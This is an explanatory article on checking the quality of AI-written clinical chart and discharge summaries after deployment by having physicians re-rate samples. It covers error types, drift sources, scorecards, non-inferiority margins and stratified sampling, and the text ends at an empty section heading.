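# Checking AI-written clinical summaries after go-live by having physicians rate samples again

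## What AI summaries do in hospitals and why their quality can change after go-live

An AI summary is a language model's condensed version of a patient's record, written for a clinician. The model works from a written instruction, called a prompt, and whatever notes and results the software supplies. Summaries are appealing because records are long and take time to review. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that outpatient notes grew 60% longer in a decade and that clinicians spend more than five minutes reviewing a single chart.

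A hospital will usually test a summariser before go-live, when the tool is first used in the care of real patients. The test measures how the tool performed at that time, on those patients. The summaries can later get worse or better without anyone at the hospital intending it. Some hospitals therefore ask clinicians to rate a new sample at intervals and compare the scores with those from before go-live.

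### Who reads the summaries and who signs them

Clinicians read a chart summary before a visit, either before the notes or instead of them. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025) followed 22 clinicians at NYU Langone Health in New York who saw such a summary when they opened the chart before each appointment. The tool came from Epic, which supplies the hospital's record software, and nobody signs the summaries it produces.

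AI can also draft the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes in prose what happened between admission and going home. This text remains in use after discharge, and the patient's next doctor may have little else to go on. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) describes Stanford's drafting system, which produces a one-line summary, a short narrative and an account of each medical problem. A clinician reviews, edits and signs the draft, so it enters the record under a doctor's name. Editing doesn't guarantee accuracy, and *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which sorts clinicians' changes to such drafts, allows for edits that introduce new errors.

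The loosest of the three forms is an answer to a question about the record. A user types something like "any recent chemotherapy for this patient?" and the software searches the chart and replies. Stanford's ChatEHR works this way (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*). So does Duke's Scout, which links each claim to its source passage (Gao, Balu and colleagues, *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*). The person who asked, who may be a physician, a nurse or a transplant coordinator, reads the answer, and again no one signs it. People also use these chat tools for chart summaries. About 30% of ChatEHR queries were requests for one, and summarising was among the most common uses of the assistant that Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel installed at a Belgian university hospital (2025, *Implementation of large language models in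 electronic health records*).

The reader is responsible for checking a summary, whether or not it has been signed. Kahl and colleagues write that the physician must verify the summary and would be liable for acting on a mistake in it. Stanford also tells users to verify summaries in its training video for ChatEHR.

### Omissions, hallucinations and inaccuracies

An invented patient's record describes a 71-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) who takes apixaban, a blood thinner. She comes in with pneumonia and receives intravenous ceftriaxone, and her fever settles within two days. The ward team continues her apixaban throughout her stay. A CT scan confirms the pneumonia and also shows a 9 mm nodule in her right lung, for which the radiologist advises a repeat scan in three months. She goes home on day five.

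The AI summary reads:

> 71-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, admitted with pneumonia confirmed on CT. Fever settled within two days on intravenous ceftriaxone. Apixaban stopped on admission. Physiotherapy cleared her for home and she left on day five.

The physiotherapy assessment is a hallucination, a statement that nothing in the record supports. The line about apixaban is an inaccuracy because it contradicts the record. The nodule is an omission, a clinically important fact that is in the record but missing from the summary. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) classify an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. By that test, the nodule and apixaban errors are major, and the physiotherapy error probably is not.

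Studies classify these errors differently. Shah and colleagues separate hallucination from inaccuracy, as above, while Kahl and colleagues count both as hallucination, including a summary that misstated the severity of a patient's narrowed heart valve. One summary at NYU Langone contained an error like the apixaban example, stating that a patient was not on anticoagulation (blood-thinning treatment) when the patient was.

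Clinicians report omissions far more often than false statements. In Kahl and colleagues' San Diego test, ten physicians commented on 147 summaries and noted missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other factual errors 5 times. The tool used the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens (fragments of words) at a time, so some facts were missing because the notes containing them did not fit. The model also left out facts from notes it did receive, such as one patient's work-up for a kidney transplant. Later tools show the same pattern. NYU Langone's clinicians marked 86 of 444 summaries as too short or missing something important and 13 as inaccurate or made up. In a Dutch hospital in 2025, eight clinicians compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries without knowing which ones a human had written. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge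 summaries* reports that they scored the AI versions lower on completeness and about equal on correctness.

These counts cover only what readers noticed, and omissions are hard to notice. A reader who knows the patient may spot a false sentence, but the summary above reads just as smoothly without the missing nodule. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, notes that the reader has to recognise what is absent. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) argue that a checker looking for omissions has no fixed list of claims to verify. Someone must go through the chart, decide which facts matter, and then check whether the summary includes them.

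In their data, the 5,000 Stanford-reviewed admissions held 2.9 million sentences, or roughly 580 each. Clinicians' own hospital courses directly stated the content of only 5.9% of those sentences. Summarising therefore mostly means leaving things out, and readers cannot tell from the finished text which omissions were mistakes.

A clinician with ten minutes between patients reads the summary to avoid reading the full notes. Five of the 22 clinicians at NYU Langone said they sometimes skipped the full notes because of the summary. Fluent, confident wording may make this worse by making the summary seem more reliable than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but finds no study that tested it directly.

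It is less settled how much harder omissions are for a careful human reviewer to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions, but they did no better with the factual errors. In a small trial in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians looked for gaps with the source and the summary side by side. On their own, they highlighted 52.2% of the passages that a detection tool had flagged as omitted. Some of those flags may have been wrong, so the share they didn't highlight is not an exact miss rate. Still, the conditions were much easier than those of a morning in clinic.

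### What can change after go-live

Drift here means a lasting change in the quality of a tool's output, whatever the cause. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) lists several sources: updates to the model, its instructions or its tools; new templates in the records it reads; and a shifting mix of patients. Wider use and the reuse of AI text are also sources of drift.

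When a vendor replaces the model behind a product, every summary can change on the same day. Whether the hospital knows depends on who runs the software. Users at NYU Langone could not see the exact version and had to rely on Epic's documentation, which indicated GPT-4-turbo. Unless the contract requires the vendor to give notice, a hospital may not learn of a change, because the product's name and screen can stay the same. Stanford runs its own platform and chooses its own models, so it knows when one changes. It reruns the test set for each of its automated tasks whenever a supplier updates or retires a model. The new model may well be better. The San Diego tool was limited to 8,192 tokens, for example, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 accepted 400,000 by the time the tool's evaluation was published. But the old model's scores are weak evidence of whether the new one is better or worse.

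Editing a prompt or retrieval step can also change quality suddenly. Asgari and colleagues tested a system that wrote notes from 25 recorded primary-care consultations, and doctors checked every sentence. In a version that added a step to extract the facts first, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with an earlier version. A different rewrite of that earlier version's prompt cut major omissions from 24 to 10. The sample was small and consultation notes are not chart summaries, so the effect sizes will not carry over, but the results show that a well-meant edit can make errors more or less common.

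Retrieval, the selection of what the model reads, matters as much as the prompt's wording. One of Stanford's hospital-course workflows writes its first draft from only the admission note and the last progress note, so a fact recorded only between those notes reaches the summary only if a later step adds it. A hospital knows about the prompt edits it makes itself, but in a purchased product the vendor may control the prompt. At NYU Langone, staff could not change the prompt and sent their requests to the vendor. The San Diego tool used one fixed prompt at every site, so an edit would affect emergency medicine and primary care at the same time.

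Changes in how notes are written can alter a summariser's input even when the summariser itself stays the same. A department might move the medication list to another section, for example, or start copying last week's results into each daily note. The input can change suddenly when a new template goes live, or gradually as habits lengthen the notes over the years. Although the hospital makes these changes itself, the team that maintains the summariser may never hear about them. Stanford's staff check for them by periodically extracting some test patients' records again and comparing them with the originals, which also catches failed data retrieval.

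The average quality of summaries can change as more departments start using the tool. ChatEHR's chat interface went from 150 pilot users to a release across the health system in September 2025, and it had more than 3,400 active users by July 2026, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page. Each added department can shift the hospital-wide average abruptly, but many small shifts can look like a gradual change. The hospital always knows about a wider rollout, since it grants the access, but it may not think of it as a change to the tool. In Stanford's two early pilots, physicians judged two-thirds of the pre-visit summaries in an ear, nose and throat clinic usable, while only one-eighth of the summaries of a nursing shift were judged usable. The pilots differed in their prompts and data as well as their readers, so they don't show how one tool performs when it moves between wards, but good results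 in the clinic clearly did not predict good results on the ward.

A hospital's case mix, meaning the kinds of patients and records it handles, usually changes slowly as the population ages or a service grows. It can also change suddenly, for instance when the hospital opens a transplant programme. No one announces the change, but admissions data will show it. It matters because tests often cover a narrow range of cases. The Stanford evaluation in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* included only stays of 2 to 14 days, so it did not test how good the drafts would be after six weeks in intensive care.

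The last cause is AI-written text entering the notes that later summaries draw on, which is the slowest cause and the hardest to see. Four of the 22 clinicians at NYU Langone had put AI summary text into their notes. The San Diego tool reads past discharge summaries, so a hospital-course draft that lost the lung nodule could become the source for next year's chart summary. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an AI scribe, software that writes up a consultation, whose note leaves out that the patient should seek emergency care if chest pain returns. A faithful summary of that note would also lack the instruction, and a rater comparing the two would find nothing wrong. Unless the notes label the passages a model wrote, the hospital can't tell how much AI-written text they contain.

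How much AI-written text in a chart harms later summaries is unknown. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models lost rare findings and much of their medical vocabulary over four generations when each generation was trained solely on the output of the one before. An unchanged model reading a chart with some AI text in it is a different process, so the result does not show that its summaries get worse.

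### Why a clinician has to compare the summary with the record

Hospitals have long used prediction tools that they can check against patient records, without asking anyone's opinion. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe the American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator, which drew on data from 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals and predicts death and complications from 21 facts known before the operation. If it gives a hundred patients a 10% risk of a complication, about ten of them should have one. If the number rises to twenty, the calculator is no longer accurate for these patients.

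Nothing in the chart of the 71-year-old records whether her summary was right or wrong, and what happens to her afterwards is a poor guide to its accuracy. She may come to no harm from a wrong summary because her own doctor remembers the scan, or she may fall ill for reasons unrelated to the summary. Comparing the summary with a model answer does not help much either, since two good doctors would write different hospital courses. That leaves clinical review, in which clinicians check the output against the source and judge whether it is correct, complete and safe. Abou Mrad and colleagues treat this review as the ground truth for open-ended clinical text.

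Signals from live use are helpful, but they cannot replace having physicians rate samples again. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users leave feedback. At NYU Langone, several of the inaccuracies that clinicians reported were misreadings of a correct summary, and in San Diego, some summaries with a positive rating were criticized in the comments. Edits to a draft may reflect only style preferences. Automated checking also makes errors. When Gao and colleagues manually reviewed Scout's answers for five patients, the chart supported most of the claims that the checking model had flagged as errors. Readers who never opened the full notes also cannot report omissions that only those notes would reveal.

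Periodic re-rating makes clinical review of AI summaries routine. Before go-live, clinicians read a sample of summaries alongside the patients' records and score them on a fixed scorecard, such as the nine-item PDSQI-9. These scores become the baseline. Some months later, the hospital draws a new sample from summaries produced in live use. Clinicians score it in the same way, with the records open, and the hospital compares the results with the baseline. It repeats this at intervals, and perhaps also when it learns of a new model or prompt. If the scores change, the cause may be a change in the tool, the patients or the raters, or it may be chance if the sample is small. To distinguish chance from real change with a known rate of false alarms, the hospital needs a statistical rule set in advance.

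## What counts as good enough before launch

The claim that a summariser "still meets pre-deployment quality" has a definite meaning only if the hospital specifies the scorecard, the cases, the raters and how much worse the summaries may get before it acts. The scorecard matters because a 4 on one may mean something different on another. The cases matter because three days of pneumonia are easier to summarise than six weeks in intensive care, and the raters matter because some doctors mark more strictly than others.

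### PDSQI-9, a scorecard for AI summaries

Croxford, Gao and colleagues created PDSQI-9 because scorecards written for doctors' own notes often work poorly for AI text (*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, 2025). Eight of its nine items are rated from 1 to 5, and the ninth is a yes-or-no question.

| Item | What the rater judges | Lowest mark | Highest mark |
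|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | Links from statements to source notes | No citations, or several wrong ones | Every statement correctly cited |
| Accurate | Truth of the statements | Several major false statements | Every statement traceable to the notes |
| Thorough | Coverage of what matters | More than one important omission | No omission that matters or might matter |
| Useful | Relevance to the intended reader | Nothing relevant | Only relevant content, in the right detail |
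| Organized | Order and grouping | Jumbled throughout | Logical order and grouping |
| Comprehensible | Clarity | Complex, unfamiliar wording | Plain, familiar wording |
| Succinct | Economy | Wordy and repetitive | No wasted words |
| Synthesized | Connections between facts | Wrong connections | A complete, prioritised clinical picture |
| Stigmatizing | Language that demeans the patient | Present | Absent |

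Each point on the scales has its own description. The descriptions for Thorough come close to counting omissions. A summary gets 4 if it lacks only facts that might matter, 3 if it lacks one fact that clearly matters, 2 if it also lacks several that might matter, and 1 if it lacks more than one that clearly matters. For Accurate, a true fact with the wrong date or author lowers the score by one point, and a fact placed in the wrong clinical context lowers it by two. One major false statement lowers the score to 2. Hallucinations and inaccuracies both count here, so readers can't tell from the score alone which kind of error the rater found.

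The invented summary of the 71-year-old with pneumonia would get 3 for Thorough because it leaves out the lung nodule, and 2 at best for Accurate because it wrongly reports that she stopped her blood thinner. But it is short, clear and well ordered, so a rater could reasonably give it 5 for Useful, Organized, Comprehensible, Succinct and Synthesized. Leaving citations aside, these scores would average 4.3 out of 5.

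Croxford and colleagues validated the instrument by having seven trained physicians rate 779 summaries, which gave 8,329 item scores. GPT-4o and two openly available models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B, wrote the summaries from real records in several specialties. The raters agreed well (an intraclass correlation of 0.867, where 1 is perfect), and their scores separated good summaries from poor ones. The mix of stronger and weaker models probably raised agreement, since raters agree more easily when the summaries differ a lot. A hospital rating the output of one fairly consistent tool may see less agreement.

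In the validation, scores for Succinct and Organized fell slightly as the notes got longer (correlations of about −0.2), so a later sample with longer records could score lower even if the tool had not changed. The items also fell into four groups (organization, clarity, accuracy and utility), which together explained 58% of the variation in scores. A new model might write more clearly but less accurately, and a single total would hide both changes.

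Junior physicians took a median of 10.93 minutes per rating. At that pace, one of them would need about 18 hours to rate 100 summaries, and a second rater would double the total hours. The validation supports PDSQI-9 as a measure of quality, but each hospital has to decide which scores are acceptable for its own use.

### The older PDQI-9 and error counts

PDSQI-9 is a revision of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which doctors developed to rate each other's notes. Stetson, Bakken and colleagues tested PDQI-9 with 31 physicians on admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries in *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)* (2012). Its nine items are up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and internally consistent. PDSQI-9 keeps seven of them and replaces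 "up-to-date" and "internally consistent" with items on citations and stigmatizing language.

The scales also differ. With PDQI-9, the rater reads a description of an ideal note and scores how well the summary matches it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). A thorough note, for example, "is complete and documents all of the issues of importance to the patient". One doctor might give the pneumonia summary a 4 for thoroughness and another a 2, and both would have followed the instructions.

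Researchers also alter PDQI-9 to suit their studies. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, dropped "up-to-date" because the raters lacked the patients' other recent notes, and "useful" because the team found the definition ambiguous. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* used nine items, including a new one, "free of hallucinations". Its total still runs from 9 to 45, but a 40 on the altered version is not equivalent to a 40 on the original. Similarly, a hospital that changes its scorecard after go-live will not be able to compare new scores directly with its baseline.

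The main alternative to a scorecard is to count errors. A reviewer lists each omission, hallucination and inaccuracy, then grades the harm it could do. This keeps a dangerous error visible however well the rest of the summary reads. But reviewers may disagree about whether two related gaps are one error or two, and the harm grade is a judgement about something that has not happened. Counting errors without grading harm is worse, because it gives a wrong date the same weight as a wrong blood thinner. The two methods measure different things, and a hospital can use both, because the reviewer already has the record open and can list serious errors while filling in the scorecard.

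### What three hospital studies could serve as a baseline for

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used both methods. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) compared physicians' narratives with ones GPT-4 Turbo wrote from the notes for 100 random hospital stays of three to six days from 2019 to 2022. Twenty-two attending physicians reviewed the narratives without knowing which ones the model had written. Those who looked for errors could check the narratives against the notes from the stay.

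The AI narratives averaged 3.67 out of 5 for overall quality and the physicians' averaged 3.77, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI narratives averaged 2.91 errors each and the physicians' 1.82, and omissions made up most of that gap. A typical AI error was no more harmful than a typical physician error, with both averaging about 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 7. But the AI narratives had more errors, and reviewers gave them a higher score for overall potential harm (0.84 against 0.36). Both scores are low, and only one AI narrative and no physician narratives reached 4, the level for potential permanent harm.

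A study like this could give a hospital a baseline for the accuracy and completeness of unedited drafts for short stays on a general medical ward. It would be of little use for surgery or intensive care. Later rounds would also need the same kinds of reviewer, because different groups of doctors may score differently. Primary care doctors at UCSF gave the AI narratives 3.51 for concision, while doctors from skilled nursing facilities gave them 4.18.

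*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of AI and physician summaries at the University Medical Centre in Groningen, the Netherlands. The cases came from 16 departments in one week of April 2025, and the AI summaries came from Epic's drafting tool, which ran on GPT-4o. Two clinicians scored each summary from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the AI and the physicians.

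The raters also said whether they would trust each summary in routine care. Both raters trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's. They both rejected nine AI summaries and no physician summaries. Twenty AI summaries scored 2 or less for completeness, and half of these lacked the clinical course, which is the main thing a discharge summary is for. According to the study, some of the gap in trust may reflect a dislike of AI style, which clinicians can sometimes recognise, but this doesn't explain why the clinical course was missing from some summaries.

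The Groningen raters reported no hallucinations, but they did not have the patients' records. Without the record, a reader can catch an invented fact only if it is implausible or conflicts with something else in the text. The study is therefore a weak baseline for accuracy. It would work better as a baseline for whether receiving doctors, who often have only the summary, find it acceptable, and for how often summaries fail badly in each department. Most scores were also close to the maximum, which leaves little room to detect an improvement and, according to the study, may have hidden small differences.

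*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) measured how much editing drafts needed at NYU Langone, using 100 general medical admissions of four to eight days from December 2023. Ten resident physicians each had ten minutes with a patient's record and three minutes to improve a hospital course, without knowing whether a physician or Epic's tool had written it. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physician text.

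The percentage is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer version. The AI drafts were longer, at 282 words against 226 for the physicians'. The residents changed about 617 characters in the AI drafts and 782 in the physicians', a difference that was not statistically significant. The measure also doesn't reflect how important a change is. Correcting "Apixaban stopped on admission" takes a few keystrokes, while reordering a harmless paragraph can change hundreds of characters.

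Eight attending physicians then compared the edited versions, making 200 judgements. They found the AI versions more complete but also more prone to confabulations, the study's word for hallucinated or erroneous entries. The physician version was freer of these in 52 judgements, most of them by a slight margin, and the AI version in 19, with no difference in the rest. These errors were in the text after residents had edited it. Small and colleagues did not count errors in the raw drafts or assess how much harm the remaining errors could do.

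*Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025) notes that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient may have been too short for residents to notice subtle errors. A doctor who has cared for the patient all week might catch more. A hospital could use this design to set a baseline for editing effort and the quality of the final note, as long as later rounds keep the same time limits, but the results would not show whether the unedited drafts had become less accurate.

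All three studies compare AI with physicians, whereas a re-rating round compares a tool with its own earlier output. A tool can get worse after go-live and still match the physicians, especially if it started out better than them. A hospital also can't use another hospital's scores in place of its own. UCSF's reviewers gave AI narratives an average of 3.72 out of 5 for comprehensiveness, while Groningen's gave a median of 4.5 for completeness. The raters, patients, definitions and access to the record all differed, so the higher score may not mean that Groningen's tool was better.

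### How much loss is acceptable

The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss of quality that a hospital would accept, and the hospital has to set it before anyone sees the new scores. The term comes from drug trials, where a new treatment may be cheaper or easier to take, so it only has to be not much worse than the old one. Researchers estimate the difference between the two with a 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The new treatment passes only if the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the margin. The European Medicines Agency's guideline on choosing a margin calls for both clinical and statistical reasons and states that no single rule covers every situation.

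Duke tested Scout, its tool for searching and summarising records, in a trial where twenty clinicians and other staff completed 200 cases in total, half with Scout and half with the record alone. Senior physicians scored the results from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and relevance, without knowing which cases had used Scout. Gao and colleagues set the margin at 0.5 points.

Each whole number on Duke's scale stands for a different level of usability. For accuracy, an 8 means no clinically significant errors, while a 7 allows one error of moderate clinical relevance. An average loss of less than 0.5 is therefore less than half a level. Early scores had mostly fallen between 6 and 10, so the 0.5 margin was about a tenth of the range in use. The evaluating physicians agreed that they would not notice a difference that small in practice.

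Scout passed on all three measures. Compared with the record alone, its scores were 0.20 points higher for accuracy (interval −0.20 to 0.61), 0.05 higher for relevance (interval −0.33 to 0.43) and 0.84 higher for completeness. People using Scout in the trial did about as well as people without it, or better. A hospital could use the same test to compare a re-rating round with its baseline, since the trial doesn't show whether Scout's answers will stay as good over time.

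The half-point figure does not transfer to other scales, because half a point is a twentieth of a scale from 0 to 10 but an eighth of a scale from 1 to 5. Even on Duke's scale, very different changes could produce an average loss of 0.5. Half the answers might drop from 8 to 7, which physicians might not notice. Or nine in ten might stay the same while the tenth drops from 8 to 3, which physicians should not accept, because a 3 on that scale means the text is misleading and potentially harmful.

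A hospital should also measure the margin from the original baseline. If it compares each round only with the one before, a tool could lose 0.4 points four times in a row, pass every time and end up 1.6 points worse than at go-live.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Without a margin, a hospital may test whether the new scores differ significantly from the old ones and take a non-significant result as evidence that the scores have not changed. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned against reading medical trials this way. A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no change, but they may be just as compatible with a serious decline.

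Suppose a hospital rates summaries from 0 to 10 and sets a margin of 0.5, the largest fall in the average score it will accept. It rates 30 summaries before go-live and 30 afterwards, and the average falls by 0.4. If scores typically vary by about 1.2 points from one summary to another, the 95% interval for the change runs from roughly −1.0 to +0.2. The hospital cannot conclude from this that the tool is as good as before. The interval includes zero, so the fall is not statistically significant, but it also includes a loss of a full point, which is twice the margin.

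Conversely, a tool can pass despite a statistically significant decline if the sample is large. With 300 summaries in each round and a decline of 0.2, the interval runs from about −0.39 to −0.01. The interval excludes zero, so the decline is significant, but the tool passes because the largest plausible decline is smaller than the margin.

The UCSF result for overall quality is ambiguous in the same way. The AI narratives scored 0.10 points lower than the physicians', and the researchers tested for a difference without setting a margin. If the two sets of scores are treated as independent, the published figures give an interval of roughly −0.25 to +0.05 for the difference. The narratives came in pairs, so the exact interval would differ somewhat. The AI narratives would pass with a margin of 0.3 on the five-point scale, but not with a margin of 0.2.

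### When the average stays the same and serious errors double

A margin on the average score can still miss the change that matters most. Imagine that a vendor replaces the model behind a summariser. The new model writes better prose but leaves out important facts more often. Raters give each summary one overall score from 1 to 5, and any summary with a serious error gets a 2. For every 100 summaries the tool produces, the scores are:

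| | Score of 2 (serious error) | Score of 4 | Score of 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 4 | 56 | 40 | 4.32 |
| After the change | 8 | 44 | 48 | 4.32 |

Eight summaries that would have scored 4 now score 5 because they read better. Four others drop from 4 to 2 because they lack something important. The gains and losses cancel out, so the average stays the same, and the median is still 4. But a hospital that produces 1,000 summaries a month would go from 40 with a serious error to 80.

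These numbers are invented, but the same problem appears in milder form in the published studies. In Groningen, the median totals were identical, but the AI had more summaries that clinicians would not trust. At UCSF, the quality ratings were close, but the AI narratives had about 60% more errors.

The baseline therefore needs to include both the average and the share of summaries with at least one serious error. The hospital has to define "serious" beforehand, for instance by using Asgari and colleagues' test for a major error. It should also set a separate limit on how far that share may rise, because the share can rise while the average stays within its margin. The hospital needs to count omissions, hallucinations and inaccuracies separately, since a new model may make fewer errors of one kind and more of another.

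The hospital should also keep the mark for each item on each summary, because the marks can't be recovered from a total. Each score should stay linked to the rater, the department, the length of stay and the amount of text in the record, so that a later team can tell whether it is comparing similar cases. If clinicians edit the drafts, the baseline should hold the unedited versions, because the signed notes might stay just as good while the drafts get worse and doctors spend longer fixing them.

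## How a sample is drawn and rated again

A re-rating round should repeat the baseline so closely that, if the scores differ, the summaries are the likely reason.

### The steps of a round

A round begins with a list of every summary the tool produced in the period, which the software's logs should supply. It should include summaries that nobody opened and requests that produced no summary, since a tool that fails more often has got worse. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* shows how easily cases drop out. Of the 1,065 patients who left the Groningen hospital in the study week, only 300 had a finalised physician's letter to compare with. The researchers excluded eight of these, six because the tool had failed to produce a summary, which left 292 pairs, or 27% of the week's discharges. If doctors finish their letters sooner after simple stays,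 these cases were easier than usual.

A computer then draws the sample at random, along with a few spares in case a record turns out to be unusable. The team needs a rule for when a spare may replace a case, and "too long to review" should not count as a reason. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, scores for Thorough fell as the notes got longer (a correlation of −0.31), so a team that skips long charts will probably overestimate the tool's average score.

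Raters need the patient's record as it stood when the model wrote the summary. Three months after the 71-year-old with pneumonia goes home, her chart will contain the repeat scan. A rater who can see that the nodule has grown will judge its omission from the summary more harshly than a baseline rater who saw only the radiologist's advice. The hospital therefore has to either save a copy of the record when the summary is written or hide every later entry from raters.

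Each sample should also include the exact text the model received. Epic's tool in Groningen, for example, did not receive imaging findings or laboratory results as separate data, so it could use a scan result only if a note mentioned it. Raters should compare the summary with the full chart, so that a fact missing from the model's input still counts as an omission. The saved input then shows whether the model left out a fact it had received or never received it.

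Two clinicians should rate each summary, and the pairs should rotate so that all the raters have some cases in common. Without that overlap, a low average could come from either a strict rater or a hard set of cases. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) describes three physicians who scored 24 AI-drafted reports from 1 to 10. The paper attributes the differences between their averages (5.31, 4.28 and 5.00) to differing tolerance for AI text. But each physician appears to have scored a different eight reports, so the one with the lowest average may have had the worst reports.

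The order of the cases can also affect the ratings. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) presents a statistical model of rating in which a rater's strictness can depend on the quality of the previous item. For example, a decent summary may look worse right after an excellent one. Shuffling the cases separately for each rater stops this effect from favouring any group of summaries.

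Raters then score the summaries without seeing each other's marks. For the PDSQI-9 validation, three senior physicians scored three example cases and used them in a live training session. The raters then scored three more cases independently, and the researchers checked that their scores agreed before starting the main study. Later rounds need the same training with the same examples, or new raters may learn a different standard.

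The team should decide in advance how to settle disagreements. It might send a case to a third clinician if the scores are at least two points apart or if only one rater reports a serious error. Abou Mrad and colleagues, writing about how to check AI judges against clinicians, separate disagreements over facts from disagreements over judgement. A third reader can settle whether a summary mentions a lung nodule. But there may be no single right answer about whether the summary is complete enough, in which case the disagreement is worth recording. They also recommend keeping the original ratings and reviewing a random sample of agreements, because both raters may have made the same error.

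Finally, the team compares the round with the baseline, and it must combine the ratings in the same way in both. Suppose 8% of summaries contain a serious error and each rater notices half of these errors. With one rater per summary, the team would measure a baseline rate of 4%. If a later round used two raters who miss errors independently of each other, and the team counted every error that either of them found, it would measure 6%. The measured rate would have risen by half even though the tool had not changed.

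### Why the way cases are chosen matters

Hospitals can find cases to review in four main ways.

| Sample | How summaries get in | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Every summary has the same chance | Estimating average quality and the rate of serious errors |
| Stratified | Random draws within groups, such as wards or lengths of stay | Getting enough cases from small or risky groups |
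| User-selected | Clinicians send in summaries or leave feedback | Discovering kinds of error that nobody expected |
| Problem-triggered | A complaint, an incident or an automatic flag | Finding the cause of a known problem |

User-selected cases are easy to collect and can reveal errors that a small random sample would miss, but they give a poor estimate of how often errors happen. If a tool writes 1,000 summaries a month and 50 of them contain a serious error, the true rate is 5%. Suppose clinicians send in 20 of those 50, along with 30 summaries that they disliked for other reasons. Reviewers would then find serious errors in 20 of the 50 summaries they receive, which is 40%, or eight times the true rate.

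The next month the tool is just as good, but the wards are busier and clinicians send in only 10 of the 50 summaries with serious errors, again with 30 others. The rate among submitted summaries falls to 25%, so the tool seems to have improved. The bias can also go the other way. If enthusiasts choose 50 summaries to show their colleagues and only one contains a serious error, the rate is 2%. Collecting more submissions doesn't help, because the bias comes from who sends them in and why, and clinicians can't report errors they missed.

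Problem-triggered cases have the same weakness, since someone has already decided they look bad. A hospital should still review them, but separately. If it mixes 20 complaints with 80 random cases, the error rate will partly reflect how many people complained. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reporting random and high-risk samples separately, with counts for each.

### Weighting a stratified sample back to the whole

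A simple random sample may include few summaries for the patients a hospital worries about most. If 5% of summaries describe stays of more than two weeks, a random sample of 120 will include about six of them. A stratified sample solves this by taking a set number from each group. The hospital must then weight the results, because the sample no longer resembles its caseload.

Suppose the tool wrote 2,000 summaries in a quarter and the hospital rates 40 from each of three groups:

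| Length of stay | Summaries in the quarter | Share | Rated | With a serious error | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 days | 1,600 | 80% | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 4.5 |
| 5 to 14 days | 300 | 15% | 40 | 4 (10%) | 4.2 |
| Over 14 days | 100 | 5% | 40 | 10 (25%) | 3.8 |

Without weights, 15 of the 120 summaries (12.5%) have a serious error, and the mean score is 4.17. To weight the results, the hospital multiplies each group's result by its share of all summaries and adds the products. For serious errors, this is 0.80 × 2.5% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 25%, or about 4.8%. The weighted mean score is 4.42. The weighted figures are the ones to compare with a hospital-wide baseline. The unweighted error rate is more than twice as high only because the sample contains so many long stays.

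The weights also make the overall estimate sensitive to errors among the short stays. Each short stay in the sample stands for 40 summaries, while each long stay stands for 2.5. One more serious error among the short stays would raise the overall rate by two percentage points, but one more among the long stays would raise it by only about an eighth of a point. The design therefore covers long stays well but makes the overall rate less certain.

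Weights can also separate a change in the tool from a change in the patients. Suppose that a year later the error rate within each group is the same, but long stays have grown from 5% to 10% of the total and short stays have shrunk from 80% to 75%. The overall error rate is then 5.9% with the new shares, but still 4.8% with the old ones. The old shares are right for judging whether the tool has changed, and the new ones for judging how many errors now reach clinicians. Both figures belong in the report of the round. This works only if the groups capture what has changed. Grouping by length of stay would miss a new transplant programme whose patients stay about as long as everyone else.

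### When to hold a round

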